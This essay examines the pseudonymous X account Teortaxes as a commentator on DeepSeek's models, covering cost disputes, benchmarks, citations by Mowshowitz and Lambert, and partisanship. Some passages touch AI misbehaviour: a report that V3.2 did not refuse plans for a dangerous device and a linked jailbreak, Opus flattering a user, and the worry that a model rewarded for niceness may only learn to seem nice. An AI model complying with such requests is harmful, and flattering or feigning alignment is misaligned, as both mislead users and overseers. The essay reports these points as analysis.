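# Teortaxes as an interpreter of DeepSeek: influence, reception and track record

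## What is the Teortaxes account, and what is DeepSeek?

Teortaxes (@teortaxesTex) is a pseudonymous X account that comments in English on Chinese artificial intelligence. It is known mostly for its posts about DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that builds large language models. The account's author is a self-described DeepSeek fan. It had about 69,300 followers in July 2026. Many of the posts survive only as quotations in newsletters or on the news aggregator Digg.

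Digg has also automatically sorted 198 of the account's recent posts by subject. The largest group, 20.3%, dealt with the AI race between the United States and China. Model benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks used to compare models) made up 19%, Chinese models 18.5% and DeepSeek 15.8%. These percentages are only approximate, because the sorting was automated and the categories overlap. A post about a DeepSeek model's score on a coding test, for example, could fit three of them. Still, the figures suggest that people who follow the account for DeepSeek will also see many posts about geopolitics.

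### The company and its models

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023. He already ran High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. It had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for its trading models before US export controls took effect. Venture capitalists turned Liang down, so High-Flyer paid for the research. DeepSeek therefore had no outside investors and little pressure to sell anything.

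That changed in 2026. In July, Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported that the company registry listed new shareholders, including a state AI investment fund with about 0.28%. Liu's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (2026) reported that the technology group Tencent invested about 10 billion yuan, more than any other outside investor.

DeepSeek became known for releasing its models for free. It publishes *open weights*, meaning that anyone can download a model's trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and run it. For example, DeepSeek offers V4.1 Flash on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Running such a model takes powerful hardware. The programmer Simon Willison, in *34 posts tagged “deepseek”*, listed V3.2 at 690 gigabytes. But he also noted that a developer ran a compressed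 version of one V3 update on a $9,499 Mac within hours of the update's release in March 2025.

The release list in DeepSeek's developer documentation gives the dates of the main models:

| Date | Model | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | General-purpose model with 671 billion parameters |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | Reasoning model built on V3 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model that can answer with or without written-out reasoning |
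| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | Model that can reason while it uses tools, plus "Speciale", a variant for very long reasoning |
| 24 April 2026 | V4 (preview) | Two sizes, Pro and Flash |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1 Flash | Smallest model of a new family, able to take in images |

DeepSeek released smaller updates between these dates, such as R1-0528 in May 2025 and V3.2-Exp that September. The April release of V4 was only a preview, as Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026) also reported, and the full release of V4 Pro came on 13 August. A month later, in the launch notice for V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek (2026) told customers that it would send their V4 Pro requests to the new model until a V4.1 Pro was ready.

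### From V3 to the market shock

The V3 report has 139 technical authors. In it, DeepSeek described training the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had cut down to satisfy US export rules. DeepSeek estimated the cost at about $5.6 million by multiplying the chip hours by an assumed price of $2 an hour.

That is the price of one training run. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models and writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, pointed out that it omits earlier experiments, salaries, electricity and the chips themselves. He estimated the cost of running DeepSeek for a year at closer to $500 million, perhaps over $1 billion.

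R1 followed within a month. It is a *reasoning model*, trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. For example, Willison tests each new model by asking it to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. V3.2, a later DeepSeek reasoning model, first set a wheel radius of 40 and a distance of 180 between the wheel centres, then placed the seat and handlebars before drawing. The Speciale variant spent at least ten minutes on the geometry but still produced a distorted bicycle.

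DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 through *reinforcement learning* (RL). According to the researcher Nicholas Carlini, whom Willison quotes, DeepSeek gave V3 many hard problems and trained it to do more of what it did when it succeeded and less of what it did when it failed. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answers.

DeepSeek released R1 alongside six smaller models made by *distillation*, that is, by training one model on the outputs of another. It started with Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta, and trained them on R1's answers. People also accuse labs of distillation when they suspect them of training on a competitor's answers, and V3 had already given some grounds for suspecting DeepSeek. When the researcher Lucas Beyer asked V3 eight times which model it was, it answered GPT-4, an OpenAI model, five times. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter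 writer who worries about catastrophic risks from AI, thought this was weaker evidence than it seemed. The internet is full of text in which an AI calls itself GPT-4, so V3 could have picked up the phrase without anyone at DeepSeek training on OpenAI's outputs. The answers did suggest that DeepSeek had filtered its data carelessly.

Investors noticed all this late, on Monday 27 January 2025, a week after R1. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, and the company lost close to $600 billion in value, the biggest one-day drop for any US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. The tech-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. By then DeepSeek's free assistant had passed ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, and investors feared that cheap Chinese models would undercut the American leaders, according to StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop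 Amid DeepSeek Disruption*.

At the end of that year, Mowshowitz (2025), in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, attributed the reaction to several causes coinciding. DeepSeek had a slick app and a model that let users watch it reason, and people compared the $6 million cost of V3 with OpenAI's entire budget of billions. Many concluded that China had caught up. Mowshowitz puts the gap at about eight months, shorter than earlier estimates but much longer than the talk that week implied.

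The cost figure behind much of the panic had been in a public report since 26 December. Someone who read the report in its first week could have understood what the figure covered about a month before the stock market reacted.

### What the later releases added

With V3.1, DeepSeek turned towards *agentic tasks*, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools. To fix a bug, for example, the model reads a project's files, changes some code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. DeepSeek supplied sample prompts for a coding agent and a search agent with the release.

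Work of that kind fills a model's *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once. Developers count it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GLM-4.6, a rival Chinese model from autumn 2025, could hold 200,000 tokens. DeepSeek advertised one million for V4, enough for several long novels.

People have long disputed how close any of these models came to the *frontier*, the level of the most capable AI models available at a given date, partly because the frontier moves. In December 2025 Mowshowitz compared V3.2 with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In September 2026 Liu compared V4.1 Flash with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Nobody can therefore check a claim that DeepSeek has reached the frontier unless it includes a date.

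Most of the evidence in these disputes comes from benchmarks. For example, Willison cites the polyglot benchmark of the coding tool aider, on which the March 2025 update of V3 scored 55%, second only to Claude 3.7 Sonnet among models that do not reason before answering. A low score is fairly damning, but a high score is less informative because developers can tune a model to the kinds of question that benchmarks contain, and it may then disappoint in ordinary use.

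### Why outsiders wanted an interpreter

Because DeepSeek's weights are open, anyone with enough hardware, or a few cents to rent it, can test whether a model writes decent code. Outsiders can't tell from the weights what the training really cost, how many chips the company has or what it will build next, so they depend on the technical reports and whatever else DeepSeek chooses to say.

DeepSeek's reports are hard to read. In the one on V3, DeepSeek described a scheme called DualPipe for running many chips in parallel, a way of doing much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers (less exact than the usual 16 or 32 bits, but lighter on memory), and custom software to manage traffic between chips whose connections differ in speed. These details were central to a political argument about US export controls on chips. When V3 came out, Mowshowitz took the view that DeepSeek had needed all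 that engineering only because it was short of chips, so the controls were having an effect. Others read the same report as evidence that clever engineering could make up for restricted chips, which would make the controls weaker than their supporters hoped.

Even an experienced reader could struggle with DeepSeek's papers. By December 2025 Mowshowitz had written at least seven posts on the company. When V3.2 appeared, Teortaxes jokingly threatened to bully him into reading the paper. Mowshowitz read it and noted a new attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates each word to the others) that reduces the computation needed to process long texts, but conceded, "I lack the expertise to appreciate the interesting technical aspects."

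DeepSeek says little outside its reports. A month after the market shock, it had kept quiet about its team, internal structure and research schedule, and had told the public it had only three official social media accounts, according to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025). Liang rarely speaks to the press and mostly uses social media to promote DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2025).

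DeepSeek has not said much more publicly since taking outside money. In September 2026 the Chinese press published many reports about a second funding round of 50 billion yuan and a possible stock market listing, and Liu noted that the company had not publicly responded to any of them. It still tends to announce products in short promotional posts. In posts about an October update to V4.1 Flash, it promised "stronger benchmark performance, faster task completion, and shorter outputs", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).

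DeepSeek has recently become more open about safety. Mowshowitz had looked for a sentence on safety testing in the V3.2 paper and found none. A year later DeepSeek published a risk policy, which TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) summarises. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and DeepSeek will rate each model separately in each area. It can release a model that is less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model. A model that matches or beats that one needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. If a model's abilities in a risk area reach the global frontier, DeepSeek will not publish the weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. The company says it remains committed to open weights, but it may not automatically release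 its largest future models on Hugging Face as it did earlier ones.

Writing about V3, Mowshowitz complained that when Chinese developers do something impressive, the news has no clear path to Western readers in a form they can trust. Mowshowitz was looking at a list of areas in which various Chinese companies supposedly led the world, and presumed that its source was quite biased, but could not say with confidence that the list was wrong. Western sources were often no help, since many of them did not know what was going on. An enthusiast who read the papers closely and posted about them in English was obviously useful in that situation, though the enthusiasm was also a reason for caution.

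## Who cites Teortaxes, and what for?

The clearest sign of Teortaxes's influence is a correction in Nathan Lambert's newsletter. Most of the other evidence comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted the account in seven of his eight posts on DeepSeek. A quotation alone is weak evidence of influence, since writers also quote people to disagree with them. The evidence is stronger when a writer accepts a claim because Teortaxes made it, and stronger still when a writer revises a text as a result.

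### The correction to Lambert's article

Soon after V3 came out, Lambert wrote *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* in Interconnects to stop people from treating the cost of one training run, about $5.6 million, as the cost of a frontier model. He said costs would come down over time, "but the cited numbers are not yet true." Readers could easily take this to mean that DeepSeek had published a false figure.

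Lambert later added a note under that sentence, thanking Teortaxes for raising the point. He explained that he mostly meant the general public's reaction, because DeepSeek "explicitly states that the costs are not the full picture". He also quoted the passage in DeepSeek's report that limits the figure to "the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and excludes earlier research and experiments.

The figure is easy to reconstruct. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, using about 180,000 chip hours per trillion. That comes to 2.66 million hours, or $5.3 million at the assumed price of $2 an hour. Later stages of training account for the small remainder.

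Labs test ideas on thousands of small models before they train a big one, and Lambert guessed that DeepSeek's tests used two to four times as much computing as V3's final training run. His own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle on a recipe for one called Tülu 3, and almost none of those runs would be counted in a cost figure like DeepSeek's. DeepSeek also used an early reasoning model to write some of V3's training data, and its figure leaves out the cost of developing that model. Lambert thought DeepSeek's chips alone would probably cost over $1 billion at the market price of an H100.

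Two days after the market crash, Mowshowitz added in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday* that $5.6 million is roughly the cost of renting that much computing in the cloud, but DeepSeek used a cluster it had built and tuned for its own software. The low number of chip hours depended on that cluster, which cost far more than $5.6 million. The figure also excludes the work of turning V3 into R1.

Teortaxes's correction did not change Lambert's argument about costs. The Interconnects article still calls it "deceptive" to price a model by the market cost of its final run, but it no longer suggests that DeepSeek had hidden anything. The company had published a narrow figure and said it was narrow, and other people repeated it without the caveat.

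This became important in late January 2025, when prominent people accused DeepSeek of lying. As Mowshowitz recounts in *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, claimed on CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100 chips. Elon Musk replied "obviously". Neal Khosla called DeepSeek a Chinese government operation to make American AI unprofitable. Neither Wang nor Khosla gave evidence. The caveat in DeepSeek's report doesn't show which chips the company owned, but it answers the charge that DeepSeek had misrepresented the cost of one training run as its whole budget.

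Teortaxes had no inside information here. The sentence was in a public report, and by late January others had noticed it too. The writer Nabeel Qureshi remarked that DeepSeek itself "sort of" pointed out the broader costs. Still, Lambert, a specialist who had read the report closely enough to write a long article about it, thought the reminder warranted a correction.

### Seven posts out of eight

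In his post on V3.2, Mowshowitz lists the seven earlier posts he had written about DeepSeek. Teortaxes appears in all but one of the eight:

| Subject of the post | Date | Role of Teortaxes |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | Technical reading, user report |
| R1 | January 2025 | Technical reading, user report, forecasts, opponent on safety |
| The app and the market panic | January 2025 | User report, opponent on DeepSeek's honesty |
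| Aftermath of the crash | January 2025 | Absent |
| The accusation that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI | Early 2025 | Sceptical question about Chinese regulation |
| R1-0528 | Mid-2025 | Technical reading, forecast |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Short verdict and forecast |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | User report, technical reading |

The list leaves out his weekly round-ups of AI news, and he does not seem to have given V4 a post of its own.

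Mowshowitz quotes a great many people, so seven out of eight is less impressive than it sounds. In *DeepSeek v3*, he said that he typically does very little filtering of the user reports that reach him. Some of the quotations are trivial. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, for instance, he passes on Teortaxes's tip that one company was selling overnight use of the model at a discount. In the post about copying, Teortaxes asks how anyone knows that China really enforces its AI rules, and someone replies that people there had confirmed it.

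Other quotations clearly draw on long use of the models. Teortaxes noticed that R1 often mistook its own earlier statements for the user's, which made it worse than OpenAI's o1 at tasks that need several rounds of work. Teortaxes also liked R1's indifference to the user's feelings and compared it to a "smart helpful friend who's kind of a jerk". Mowshowitz agreed that R1 was more fun than its rivals, but thought one could take bluntness too far and gave Teortaxes as his example.

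Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek v3.1 Is Not Having a Moment* placed a three-sentence verdict from Teortaxes directly after DeepSeek's own announcement, before any test results. Few people had tried the model, so he had little else to include. In December 2025, he asked his readers for experiences with V3.2 and got almost none. The only strong praise he found was in a conversation between Teortaxes, whom he called a "perennial whale (DeepSeek) advocate", and two other users. Teortaxes became more prominent in his coverage partly because other people had stopped talking about DeepSeek.

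### The AidanBench dispute

AidanBench, a benchmark run by Aidan McLaughlin, measures whether a model can keep producing different answers without becoming incoherent. V3 came 22nd, much worse than on a coding benchmark such as aider's. McLaughlin's explanation was that labs often train on mathematics, code and academic questions, which may raise scores in those subjects without helping on unfamiliar tasks.

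Teortaxes blamed the benchmark because AidanBench combines several qualities in one number, so a model that repeats itself will score badly even if it follows instructions well. But Teortaxes acknowledged that V3 repeats itself, writing that "All DeepSeeks are *very repetitive*" and calling this "a huge defect".

The post also describes how the defect works. V3 tends to begin a new attempt by copying the start of its previous one. Because a language model continues whatever text comes before, the copied opening pushes it towards the same answer, sometimes even when it is close to the right solution. Teortaxes wasn't sure of the cause but suggested that the fault might lie in DeepSeek's attention mechanism or its reinforcement learning method, or that DeepSeek might simply be behind Western labs in the later stages of training. If copying was most of the problem, preventing the model from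 reusing its opening line might raise its score by a few hundred points.

Teortaxes then said McLaughlin could test this by publishing separate scores for coherence and novelty. If V3 was coherent but not novel, it was being marked down for one fault. If both scores were low, the hypothesis was "bogus, probably". Mowshowitz reported no such split, so his readers could not tell which was the case.

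Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who studies how models behave in long conversations, thought the fault was more fundamental. In Janus's experience, V3 also followed instructions badly when they required imagining another person's thoughts or keeping track of its own outputs. Teortaxes partly agreed, but had seen V3 use context carefully in other cases.

Mowshowitz sided with McLaughlin. He thought V3 was simply poor at what AidanBench measures, and cited Teortaxes on its "terrible output diversity". He also argued that this repetitiveness might make V3's headline scores overstate how good it was in ordinary use. Most benchmarks ask for one right answer, so a model that always gives its safest answer will do well on them. The effect is similar to turning down a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much chance goes into its choice of words, to make it more predictable.

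The two disagreed less than the argument suggests. Mowshowitz conceded that V3 was "presumably far better than its AidanBench score", which was much of what Teortaxes had been arguing. He accepted what Teortaxes said about the model's fault but not the excuse for it. In the same post, Teortaxes also acknowledged another fault after a user complained that V3 could fall into endless repetition, calling these "doom loops" DeepSeek's "most atrocious failure mode" and one reason for not using its website much.

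### The exchange on multi-agent training

The argument about R1 was more one-sided. Teortaxes thought that R1 confused itself with the user because DeepSeek had trained it to solve problems alone. As a remedy, Teortaxes proposed multi-agent training, in which one copy of the model plays a demanding user and another uses tools to try to satisfy it. After enough rounds, the second copy should learn which words are its own and get better at long tasks. Teortaxes also expected this to replace the usual method of refining a chatbot, which relies on people's ratings of its answers.

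Zack Davis, who writes about AI and philosophy, asked whether there was a plan for keeping a model's goals in line with human ones once humans were "out of the training loop", or some reason to think that its written-out reasoning would make this easy. Teortaxes answered that the trainers should reward both copies for being "very nice", after which it would be "mostly smooth sailing", but added that it "might be harder than I put it."

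Mowshowitz wrote that he laughed at this last remark. He agreed that it would be harder, and thought that even two genuinely nice models would not be enough. His other worries in *On DeepSeek's r1* help explain his objection. DeepSeek had given R1 extra training to be helpful and harmless, but apparently none to be honest. When a model learns largely from its own attempts, people also have no natural point at which to step in and check what it is learning. A reward for niceness does not remove that difficulty, because somebody or something still has to judge whether the model is nice or has only learned to seem nice.

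But Mowshowitz liked the technical half of the proposal. Although he had no idea how well it would work, he called it "certainly worth trying" and said he would do it himself if he couldn't think of anything better. Davis's question had little effect on either of them. Teortaxes answered it in a couple of lines on social media, with a retraction of sorts, and Mowshowitz had been worrying about the same thing for years.

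### When Mowshowitz took its word

Mowshowitz relied on Teortaxes most openly over R1-0528, the May 2025 update. A user known as Gallabytes had noticed that DeepSeek's writing, which used to resemble GPT-4o's, now resembled that of Google's Gemini, which suggested that DeepSeek had trained the update on Gemini's outputs. Teortaxes found the accusation sound, since Google had let users see Gemini's reasoning and DeepSeek could have copied it, but thought that training on Gemini's outputs explained only some of the improvement.

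*DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* (Mowshowitz, 2025) discusses the accusation that DeepSeek distilled its update from a competitor's model, meaning that it trained the update on that model's answers. Mowshowitz wrote that if Teortaxes thought the accusation was sound, he was inclined to believe it. He gave this reason first, then added that DeepSeek had little reason not to distill and that the update's new tone and habit of flattering users fitted the theory. He said that distillation would lower his estimate of DeepSeek, because a lab that learns from a competitor's answers may release good models while being much further from producing new advances itself.

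Mowshowitz also accepted Teortaxes's account of what the R1-0528 update was for, calling it a reasonable way to think about it. The original R1 paper had listed several weaknesses that DeepSeek planned to fix, such as poor handling of long conversations. Teortaxes cited that list to argue that R1-0528 was R1 as DeepSeek would have released it with more time and computing power. Mowshowitz used this point in his own explanation of the January panic, arguing that DeepSeek had rushed R1 out as soon as it worked, which made the company look closer to its American rivals than it was, and that people had not counted the unfinished parts. In January he had already written "I buy the claim by Teortaxes" that these missing features would be easy to add.

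Mowshowitz trusted Teortaxes less on the question of DeepSeek's honesty. During the panic, Teortaxes shared an estimate that supported the published training cost and summed it up as "ofc it checks out, Whale Will Never Lie To Us". Teortaxes also predicted that people who spread the story about 50,000 H100s would lose their reputations among technical readers. *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* calls this "an uncharacteristically naive take", which implies that Mowshowitz usually thought better of Teortaxes's judgment. He replied that any AI company might lie and that people who make false claims about AI rarely suffer for it. He still believed the published training cost, because he had seen no convincing evidence against it. The whale line was probably half a joke, but Mowshowitz's reply shows that he gave little weight to Teortaxes's confidence in the company.

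Twice in December 2025, Teortaxes seems to have slightly affected what Mowshowitz wrote. In one case, the joking threat got Mowshowitz to read the V3.2 paper, though he might well have read it anyway, since he had read the V3 and R1 papers without any threats.

Mowshowitz also took up Teortaxes's word "usemaxxed". Teortaxes had called the big American labs' models "benchmaxxed" on coding and agentic tasks, meaning tuned to score well on tests. When someone questioned this, Teortaxes changed the term to "usemaxxed", meaning tuned for what customers actually do. Mowshowitz loved the word and built part of his assessment on it in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, asking whether V3.2 might be nearly as intelligent as the leading models and lack only that final tuning. He granted that this was plausible, but said that he wanted his models usemaxxed, "because the whole point is to use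 them."

### Other writers and followers

Outside these two newsletters, there is little evidence of who cites Teortaxes or why. A daily digest of AI news tagged the account in its issue on R1-0528, along with DeepSeek's founder and several engineers who work on running open models. This shows that the digest's editors considered Teortaxes worth following on the release, but not that they relied on any particular claim.

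Some readers also find Teortaxes through quotations in Mowshowitz's posts, which appear on the forum LessWrong as well as in his newsletter. The essayist Gwern lists several of these posts in the *'DeepSeek' directory* on his website, next to DeepSeek's own papers. This brings the quotations to more people, but Mowshowitz chose all of them, so the reposts and listings are not independent endorsements of Teortaxes.

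The account's followers on X include Andrej Karpathy and John Schulman, two of OpenAI's founders, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Following the account is not an endorsement, since people in AI have good reason to follow a prolific DeepSeek commentator whether or not they trust the commentary.

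## Is Teortaxes a partisan for Chinese labs?

Teortaxes admits to favouring DeepSeek, and is a partisan in that sense. No evidence has emerged of a hidden financial reason for the praise. Whether loyalty has distorted Teortaxes's judgement of the models is harder to settle, because the posts contain both generous and unflattering verdicts.

No named critic seems to have argued at length that Teortaxes is a partisan for Chinese labs. The charge mostly appears as a label, such as "booster". The best-documented example is Mowshowitz's "perennial whale (DeepSeek) advocate", which he used while introducing an opinion he thought his readers should see.

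### An open fan

The account's profile on X reads "@deepseek_ai stan #1", a stan being a devoted fan. The posts fit that description. Teortaxes calls DeepSeek's founder "Wenfeng" and ended a post on the launch of V3.2 by thanking the company. Anyone who visits the profile can see this allegiance, but people who read Teortaxes only in quotations depend on whoever is quoting to mention it. Mowshowitz mentioned it in December 2025, but not in January 2025, when he quoted Teortaxes comparing R1 with OpenAI's o1.

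No reliable source reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese lab or the Chinese government has paid or employed Teortaxes. A stake in DeepSeek would also have been hard to get before 2026, because the company had no outside investors. The pseudonym makes a hidden financial interest harder to rule out than it would be for a commentator whose employer is public. But many people write about AI under pseudonyms, and using one is not evidence of being paid.

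A partisan can still be right about a particular claim. Teortaxes's correction to Lambert's article helped DeepSeek's reputation, and Lambert accepted it because the report contained the relevant passage. Readers can check claims like that against the source without knowing who is behind the account.

### Verdicts that went against DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek wrote in its R1 paper that the model performed comparably to o1 on reasoning tasks. Some early users were even more enthusiastic. One, Xeophon, reported that R1 averaged 67% on a private set of questions, against 58% for o1-preview, an earlier version of o1. Another found it unsettling how much better R1 was than Claude on tests of creativity.

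A user called Taelin disagreed. R1 had led Taelin to try o1 Pro, the more expensive version of OpenAI's o1, on a new problem, and Taelin was then convinced that o1 was far better than any other model. *On DeepSeek’s r1* quotes Teortaxes agreeing that o1 was "clearly substantially ahead of r1", even without counting o1 Pro.

Teortaxes also advised Liang that, for its next model, DeepSeek might urgently need "1000 more engineers" as well as more chips. The engineers didn't have to be geniuses. They would create many varied tasks whose answers a computer can check, and filter out the bad ones. Reinforcement learning uses up such tasks, so a lab that can produce them quickly can keep improving its model. Teortaxes was pointing to a weakness in work that DeepSeek had hardly described. Another commentator, 1a3orn, had noticed that the R1 paper contained almost nothing about the tasks DeepSeek had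 used.

Teortaxes ranked R1 below its main rival when enthusiasm for R1 was high and DeepSeek was claiming rough equality. This is good evidence that Teortaxes doesn't simply promote DeepSeek. Mowshowitz similarly put R1 a notch below o1. However, Teortaxes mainly meant that R1 had trouble with work that takes several rounds, so the concession was narrower than it first sounded.

Teortaxes was also lukewarm about Speciale, the long-reasoning variant of V3.2. DeepSeek advertised it as a rival to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with gold-medal results in mathematics and programming contests. Teortaxes ranked it slightly lower at launch, between Gemini and GPT-5. When a user called Vinicius, who hadn't found a use for Speciale, asked about it, Teortaxes answered that it was "not really as good as 3.2", though sometimes great at handling a huge amount of text at once if it didn't get stuck repeating itself.

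Yet *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* also quotes Teortaxes saying that Speciale's peak performance suggested "a big qualitative shift" that no lab could achieve by distillation. The two remarks are compatible, because a model can be remarkable at its best and still be worse for everyday use. But someone who saw only one of them would get quite a different impression of the model depending on which it was.

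Mowshowitz had a similar experience when he asked Teortaxes about V3.2. Teortaxes was elsewhere calling the model frontier except in coding and agentic tasks, but replied to Mowshowitz, "Nothing happened. Sleep well, Zvi", and explained that DeepSeek had only halved the price and done some more training, as expected. This was probably partly a dig, since Teortaxes added that V3.2-Exp hadn't passed "the triage" either. Still, a pure promoter would be unlikely to pass up an invitation to praise a new model to a widely read newsletter writer.

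### The comparison with Claude Opus 4.5

Teortaxes's most partisan-sounding verdict dates from December 2025. After talking to both DeepSeek's V3.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Teortaxes wrote that "objectively… Opus is not worth it", except for business coding work. Price was not the only reason, as Teortaxes also found Opus's answers often "less sharp, less interesting". Teortaxes did think Anthropic could achieve a lot with its model's personality, and added, "But I'm still burning tokens", which suggests that Teortaxes was still paying for Opus.

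John Pressman also preferred V3.2 and gave an example of the difference. He said Opus had told him he was "absolutely right" when he wasn't, while V3.2 had rudely told him that an idea of his wouldn't work when it sort of would.

Mowshowitz explained the verdict similarly. He thought some people want an abrasive sparring partner that leans towards scepticism, and that Teortaxes and Pressman "definitely fit that bill", but that most people want something else. A user could push Opus partly in that direction, but not easily the whole way. He also noticed that everyone in the conversation treated Opus 4.5 as the model to beat, ahead of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, so even the unfavourable comparison implied some respect for it.

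Teortaxes had praised R1 for its bluntness almost a year earlier, so this preference for blunt models wasn't invented to put down Opus. But it doesn't rule out loyalty to DeepSeek. Someone who likes blunt models and finds that DeepSeek makes them has a good reason to become a fan, and it is then hard for anyone, including the fan, to tell the preference from the loyalty.

The point about price has independent support. On LisanBench, a test run by a user called Lisan al Gaib, Speciale scored much higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, and cost about $3 to run instead of $35. But the same tester warned that DeepSeek's models were slow. V3.2 wrote about 20,000 tokens per answer on that test, at 30 to 40 tokens a second, so each answer took about eight to eleven minutes. Teortaxes's comparison left out speed, which was relevant because the post was about talking to the models.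 Another tester, Chase Brower, expected the slowness to put people off using V3.2 for conversation.

### Sympathetic explanations

Teortaxes's loyalty to DeepSeek shows more clearly in how Teortaxes explains its weaknesses than in whether Teortaxes admits them. R1 couldn't call outside software tools, and DeepSeek hadn't optimised it for software engineering. Teortaxes attributed such gaps to limited resources, mainly computing power. Almost a year later, when V3.2 still trailed the American models on agentic tasks, Teortaxes called this "a somewhat trivial issue of compute". Teortaxes thought the choice of training tasks may also have contributed, but that this too was mostly a matter of compute. When V3 did badly on AidanBench, Teortaxes faulted how the benchmark combined its scores.

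Any of these explanations could be right. DeepSeek was short of chips, and Mowshowitz found the explanation about R1 convincing. But they all favor DeepSeek, because if the only problem is a shortage of computing power, its researchers have made no mistake and will catch up once they have more chips. Teortaxes was less generous about the American labs' lead on agentic tasks, at least before softening "benchmaxxed" to "usemaxxed".

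The pattern has exceptions. The advice to hire 1,000 engineers addressed a problem that chips alone would not fix, and Teortaxes had suggested when discussing V3 that DeepSeek might simply be behind in the later stages of training. The clearest lapse was Teortaxes's trust in the company's honesty during the January panic. On this evidence, readers can put a fair amount of trust in Teortaxes's descriptions of a model's faults, but the explanations for those faults need more checking, particularly when they imply that the fault will soon disappear.

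### China, or open models?

Teortaxes's profile describes the AI race as a race against the centralization of power, not as "USA vs China". A post from late 2025 helps explain this view. In it, Teortaxes found something "uniquely Promethean" in DeepSeek, a reference to Prometheus, who in Greek myth stole fire from the gods and gave it to humans. The company had repeatedly reproduced, on a small budget, mathematical abilities that only the leading labs had. Teortaxes expected others to reach human-level AI first and DeepSeek to make it open, and wrote that the stealing of fire would continue "until human autonomy improves".

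This is a reasonable answer to the accusation of wanting China to win. A Chinese nationalist would presumably want a Chinese lab to be first, and might not care whether foreigners could download the result. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Teortaxes about many things, also dislikes the national framing. He complained that American politicians had used DeepSeek's success to insist on a race with China at the expense of every other consideration.

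But it doesn't answer the charge of favouring DeepSeek. Anyone who believes that open models prevent a few companies from controlling AI has a political reason, on top of any personal one, to want DeepSeek to do well. The two aims can also conflict. Mowshowitz calls DeepSeek a national champion and says that the Chinese government is promoting its models, especially in poorer countries. A state fund now owns a small share of the company. DeepSeek's success could make users less dependent on American companies while giving Beijing more influence over those users.

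A better test would be how Teortaxes treats DeepSeek's Chinese competitors. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported awe among developers and alarm in Washington, and said K3 might match the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. A supporter of open models or of China should have welcomed the release, while someone loyal only to DeepSeek might have looked for faults because Moonshot was getting the kind of attention that DeepSeek received in January 2025.

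The evidence supports calling Teortaxes a partisan for DeepSeek, but it is too limited to extend the label to Chinese labs in general. Mowshowitz chose the quotations in his DeepSeek posts for their relevance to DeepSeek, so they don't establish whether Teortaxes is equally generous to Moonshot, Alibaba or Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models. Digg's rough sorting of the account's recent posts put slightly more under Chinese models than under DeepSeek, so the account seems to cover the other labs too, but a count of subjects doesn't measure tone.

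### The missing safety tests

A commentator can describe a model's abilities accurately and still leave out an important drawback. Mowshowitz and David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, condemned DeepSeek for releasing V3.2 without reporting any safety testing. Mowshowitz objected that the company hadn't even said it considered testing unnecessary. Manheim made the same complaint in a joke in which he keeps asking whether the new model has been safety tested and DeepSeek answers only that it is a good model.

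Both were especially worried because the release was open. DeepSeek can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas a company that runs a model only on its own servers can correct it or switch it off if it turns out to help people build weapons. "I knew DeepSeek was an irresponsible lab," Mowshowitz wrote. "I didn't know they were this irresponsible." He mentioned a user's report that V3.2 did not seem to refuse requests for plans for a dangerous device, and linked to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions.

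Mowshowitz's post quotes Teortaxes on V3.2's quality, price and training, but includes no reply from Teortaxes to this complaint. Mowshowitz chose the quotations, so Teortaxes may have had a response that he didn't include. The nearest thing to an answer is the earlier exchange with Zack Davis about rewarding models for being nice, but that concerned a model's goals and didn't address what a person might do with a model that follows instructions.

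The objection has some force, at least against the posts that Mowshowitz quotes. They praise what V3.2 can do but don't mention that DeepSeek had published nothing about the model's dangers. Readers who rely on them wouldn't learn that one of Mowshowitz's conditions for choosing the model was not minding the security concerns.

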